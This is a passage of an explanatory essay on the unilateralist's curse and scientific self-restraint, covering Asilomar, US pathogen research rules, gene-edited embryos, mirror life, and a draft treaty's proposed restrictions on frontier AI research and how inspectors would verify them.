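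Suppose that publishing a result would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each group that has the result estimates this value with a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A group publishes if its estimate is positive, so it wrongly publishes only if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. If *N* groups decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.84ᴺ.

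| True value of publishing | One group | At least one of five | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31 per cent | 84 per cent | 98 per cent |
| −1 | 16 per cent | 58 per cent | 82 per cent |
| −2 | 2 per cent | 11 per cent | 21 per cent |

The formula is the same as the one for states that defect, but here no group is selfish. In the middle row, each group judges the project correctly 84 per cent of the time. The curse is worst for projects that are only moderately harmful, because these are the easiest to misjudge. It is milder if the groups have read the same reports and tend to make the same mistakes, because an extra group then adds less risk.

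The curse also applies to vetoes. If publishing would do good (a value of +1) and any one of five groups can veto it, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will wrongly block it. A worldwide rule requiring every state's approval for each experiment would therefore stop much useful work.

### Ways to lift the curse

Groups that disagree can start by sharing their evidence, which may settle the matter. But sharing is not always safe, because the evidence may itself be the dangerous result.

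Groups can be more cautious even without talking to one another. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious a group should be if projects are as likely to be good as bad and their values typically lie within about 1 of zero. With four groups, each should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value to be above 1. This cuts the chance that at least one group goes ahead with a project whose true value is −1 from 50 per cent to 9 per cent, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time.

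A vote works even better. If five groups vote on the harmful project in the example, a majority will approve it only about 3 per cent of the time. The losers must accept the result, as Fermi did when he was outvoted in March 1939, though that vote did not include the researchers in Paris. A group that cannot hold a vote can imagine one, and go ahead only if it thinks most of the others would agree.

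Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that scientists defer to existing laws and customs, such as a 2003 agreement among a group of journals to screen papers that might help people make biological weapons. But they warn that national laws can recreate the unilateralist's curse among countries. If ten national regulators were each as accurate as one group in the example, there would be an 82 per cent chance that at least one approved the harmful project.

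Deferring to the group can suppress good work. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call embarrassing. They reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. They also suggest that scholars in Galileo's time were too obedient, so the unilateralist's curse may have helped by offsetting this. Because science now rewards originality, they think the curse may be a greater danger than it was then.

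The result of a vote also depends on who gets to vote. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of the officials who could have leaked them would presumably have voted against a leak, while many members of the public would have voted in favour.

The case for deferring is therefore strongest where a mistake is permanent and could kill many people. Publishing instructions for a weapon could be such a mistake because nobody can withdraw them, whereas astronomers could still argue about Galileo's theory after he published it.

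### Scientists who restrained themselves

Since 1939 scientists and governments have tried to restrict several kinds of research:

| Restriction | Whom it covers | Known breaches or gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar rules on recombinant DNA, 1975 | Laboratories working in the open | A few minor violations, and secret Soviet weapons work |
| American funding pause on some pathogen research, 2014–17 | Projects with federal money | Private and foreign research |
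| American funding ban on dangerous pathogen research, 2026 | Projects with federal money, at home or abroad | Private research, and foreign research without American money |
| Bans on heritable genome editing | Scientists in dozens of countries | Three edited children in China |
| Call not to create mirror life, since December 2024 | Scientists and funders who accept it | None known, but nobody can make it yet |

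In 1974 a group of biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different species asked colleagues around the world to suspend some of these experiments, because they could not rule out creating a dangerous microbe. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and kept a few off limits, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Scher and colleagues cite the conference as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept bans on research.

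As far as anyone knows, laboratories kept to the pause. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then made safety rules a condition of its grants. In 1977 a team in San Francisco admitted using genetic material before officials had approved it, but this did no known harm. The NIH relaxed its rules as evidence grew that most of the work was safe.

Pausing was easier for the biologists because few laboratories could do the experiments, the pause lasted only months, and everyone expected to resume. But the rules offered no protection from scientists working in secret. Soviet biologists attended the Asilomar conference while their government was building Biopreparat, a program intended partly to use the new genetic methods in weapons.

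### American rules on pathogen research

Other biologists have deliberately made viruses more dangerous to learn how epidemics might begin. In 2012 two groups drew attention for making a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. This led to a year-long moratorium on such research, as Akst recalls in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

After a series of safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House announced a wider pause in October 2014. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), agencies stopped funding studies that made influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread among mammals. The pause initially affected 18 federally funded projects (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The NIH lifted it on 19 December 2017 (NIH, 2017).

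Officials then reviewed risky proposals one by one. They have considered only four under the 2017 system, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from ASPR, the government's health emergency office. The low number could mean that few scientists wanted to do such experiments, or that many proposals that deserved review never reached the reviewers.

President Trump ordered stricter rules for high-risk life sciences research in May 2025. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) now prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly, work that could make a microbe or toxin more harmful, more easily spread or harder to treat, with serious consequences for society. An independent body will review borderline proposals, and scientists who fail to report forbidden work can lose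 federal funding for up to five years. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), projects the NIH suspended in June 2025 will stay suspended until agencies have written their detailed rules.

The policy leaves large gaps even within the United States. It controls federal money and not private research, so according to its text, stopping all such work by American organisations would take further legislation. It also exempts most research done purely on computers, although officials will monitor how AI affects biology.

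Many scientists think the ban already goes too far. The American Society for Microbiology says it will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer laboratories and better training. The ban's definition of the research it covers is also loose, since reviewers have to judge which experiments could have serious consequences for society. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria.

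The policy "encourages global cessation" of the research but has no means of enforcing this abroad. As Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the United States finances much foreign research. It can therefore influence laboratories that want its money, but a government that pays for its own experiments can ignore the policy. American agencies will also refuse to fund any life sciences research in "countries of concern", which may leave them knowing less about the laboratories there.

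### Genome editing and He Jiankui

Editing the genes of a human embryo can change all of the resulting person's descendants. Dozens of countries prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and scientists at an international meeting in 2015 said it would be irresponsible to do so until the risks were better understood and society broadly agreed.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born the following year. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such experiments a specific crime.

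He Jiankui seems to have believed that he was doing good, much as the model of the curse would predict. Several foreign scientists knew about his plans but did not report them publicly. The public learned of the project when a journalist found it in a registry of medical trials and He released videos about it. A scientist who wanted no publicity could probably have kept such a project secret for longer.

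The norm against editing embryos has nevertheless held fairly well. Researchers have announced no further births from edited embryos since the third child, and the editing may harm the three children but does not endanger anybody else. A ban on embryo editing can therefore prevent most of the harm even if it fails once in many years, but one similar failure with a pathogen that could cause a pandemic could be enough for a disaster.

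### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, and all known organisms use the same form of each of the main ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life, meaning organisms built from the opposite forms. They feared that mirror bacteria could escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could control them. They argued that nobody should create mirror life or fund attempts to create it unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe.

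Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and the scientists thought it was probably at least a decade away. This is a good time to agree on restraint, because no government or company depends on the technology and no country is known to be racing for it. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror cells and gave up that goal. The American policy of 2026 defines dangerous research to include creating mirror organisms, so the call for restraint now has some legal force in at least one country.

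Researchers have given up little so far by not making mirror cells. Most of the hoped-for benefits, such as drugs that last longer in the body, would come from mirror molecules, which the scientists do not want to ban. But work on these molecules could also bring mirror cells closer, so funders may eventually have to limit it in ways that some chemists will dislike. It will also be harder to keep everyone to the agreement once a small laboratory can make mirror cells.

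### What a halt to AI would forbid

Large companies and two rival governments already back research on more powerful AI. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but they think that without them, better methods would undo their draft treaty's limits on training. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run small enough to need no permission could match what a run at the upper limit produces today.

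Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips than current methods.

The draft would therefore restrict research on:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
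- ways to spread training across many sites and so avoid inspection
- better AI chips and better ways to make them

An international body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow but monitor, and could change these decisions later. Member countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or help another country with it. They could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, if this did not bring superintelligence closer.

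### How inspectors would check

Chips are fairly easy to count, but to monitor research, inspectors would have to find out what people were working on. Each member would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and track where people who had done restricted research now worked. Whistleblowers could receive money and asylum.

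How practical this is depends on how many people the officials would have to watch. Scher and colleagues give these rough numbers:

| Group | Size |
|---|---|
| People critical to developing the most capable AI | Probably hundreds |
| Technical staff of the leading AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip and hardware companies | About 1 million |
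| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

Officials would need about 45 full-time interviewers to interview each of the 5,000 for a day twice a year, and about 640 to do the same for the 70,000. Two large governments could afford either, but interviewing everyone with basic knowledge would be impossible.

Many of these people would also lose their jobs. Scher and colleagues point to a centre established in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed in peaceful research. In 1939, Szilard similarly suggested paying young physicists extra for not publishing. Supporting them seems wise, since an unemployed expert has more reason to accept an offer from a government outside the agreement.

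### Academic freedom and the blurred boundary

A ban on teaching and publishing whole areas of computer science would be a serious loss of academic freedom. American law offers a partial precedent, because since 1946 it has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. But the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. Bostrom and colleagues cite this case as an example of the unilateralist's curse, because the magazine's staff pieced together a secret that four governments had each chosen to keep.

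Encryption is a less encouraging precedent. The United States controlled the export of strong encryption as if it were a weapon until 1996, but PGP, a free encryption program released in 1991, spread around the world within a few years.

The boundary between general and specific research would cause constant disputes. The transformer came from research on machine translation, which looks like the kind of specific application the draft would allow. Some safety research has the same problem, because a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Researchers often cannot know what a result will be good for until they have it. If the penalties are severe, many will avoid permitted work near the boundary, so the ban will stop more research than it prohibits. Scher and colleagues expect little damage outside AI but accept that the ban may have to be fairly broad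 within it.

### Whether a research ban could work

Scher and colleagues expect that most researchers want to obey the law and keep a respectable job. This is plausible, and Asilomar supports it. A ban would probably end most open work at companies and universities, where most progress now happens. Chip controls would also help by limiting large experiments.

A research ban would make progress harder to see. Governments can now follow much of one another's research by reading it. If nobody published, they would have to rely more on spies and informants. Scher and colleagues think determined intelligence agencies would notice a large secret project, but admit that a few researchers with common hardware could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

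The checks also depend on people doing the research. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. A year later, Amodei worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. If a permitted model can do the forbidden research itself, interviews with human experts will reveal less, and inspectors will have to monitor what people ask the model to do. Scher and colleagues do not know how difficult that would be, and they expect it to become harder the longer AI improves before a halt.
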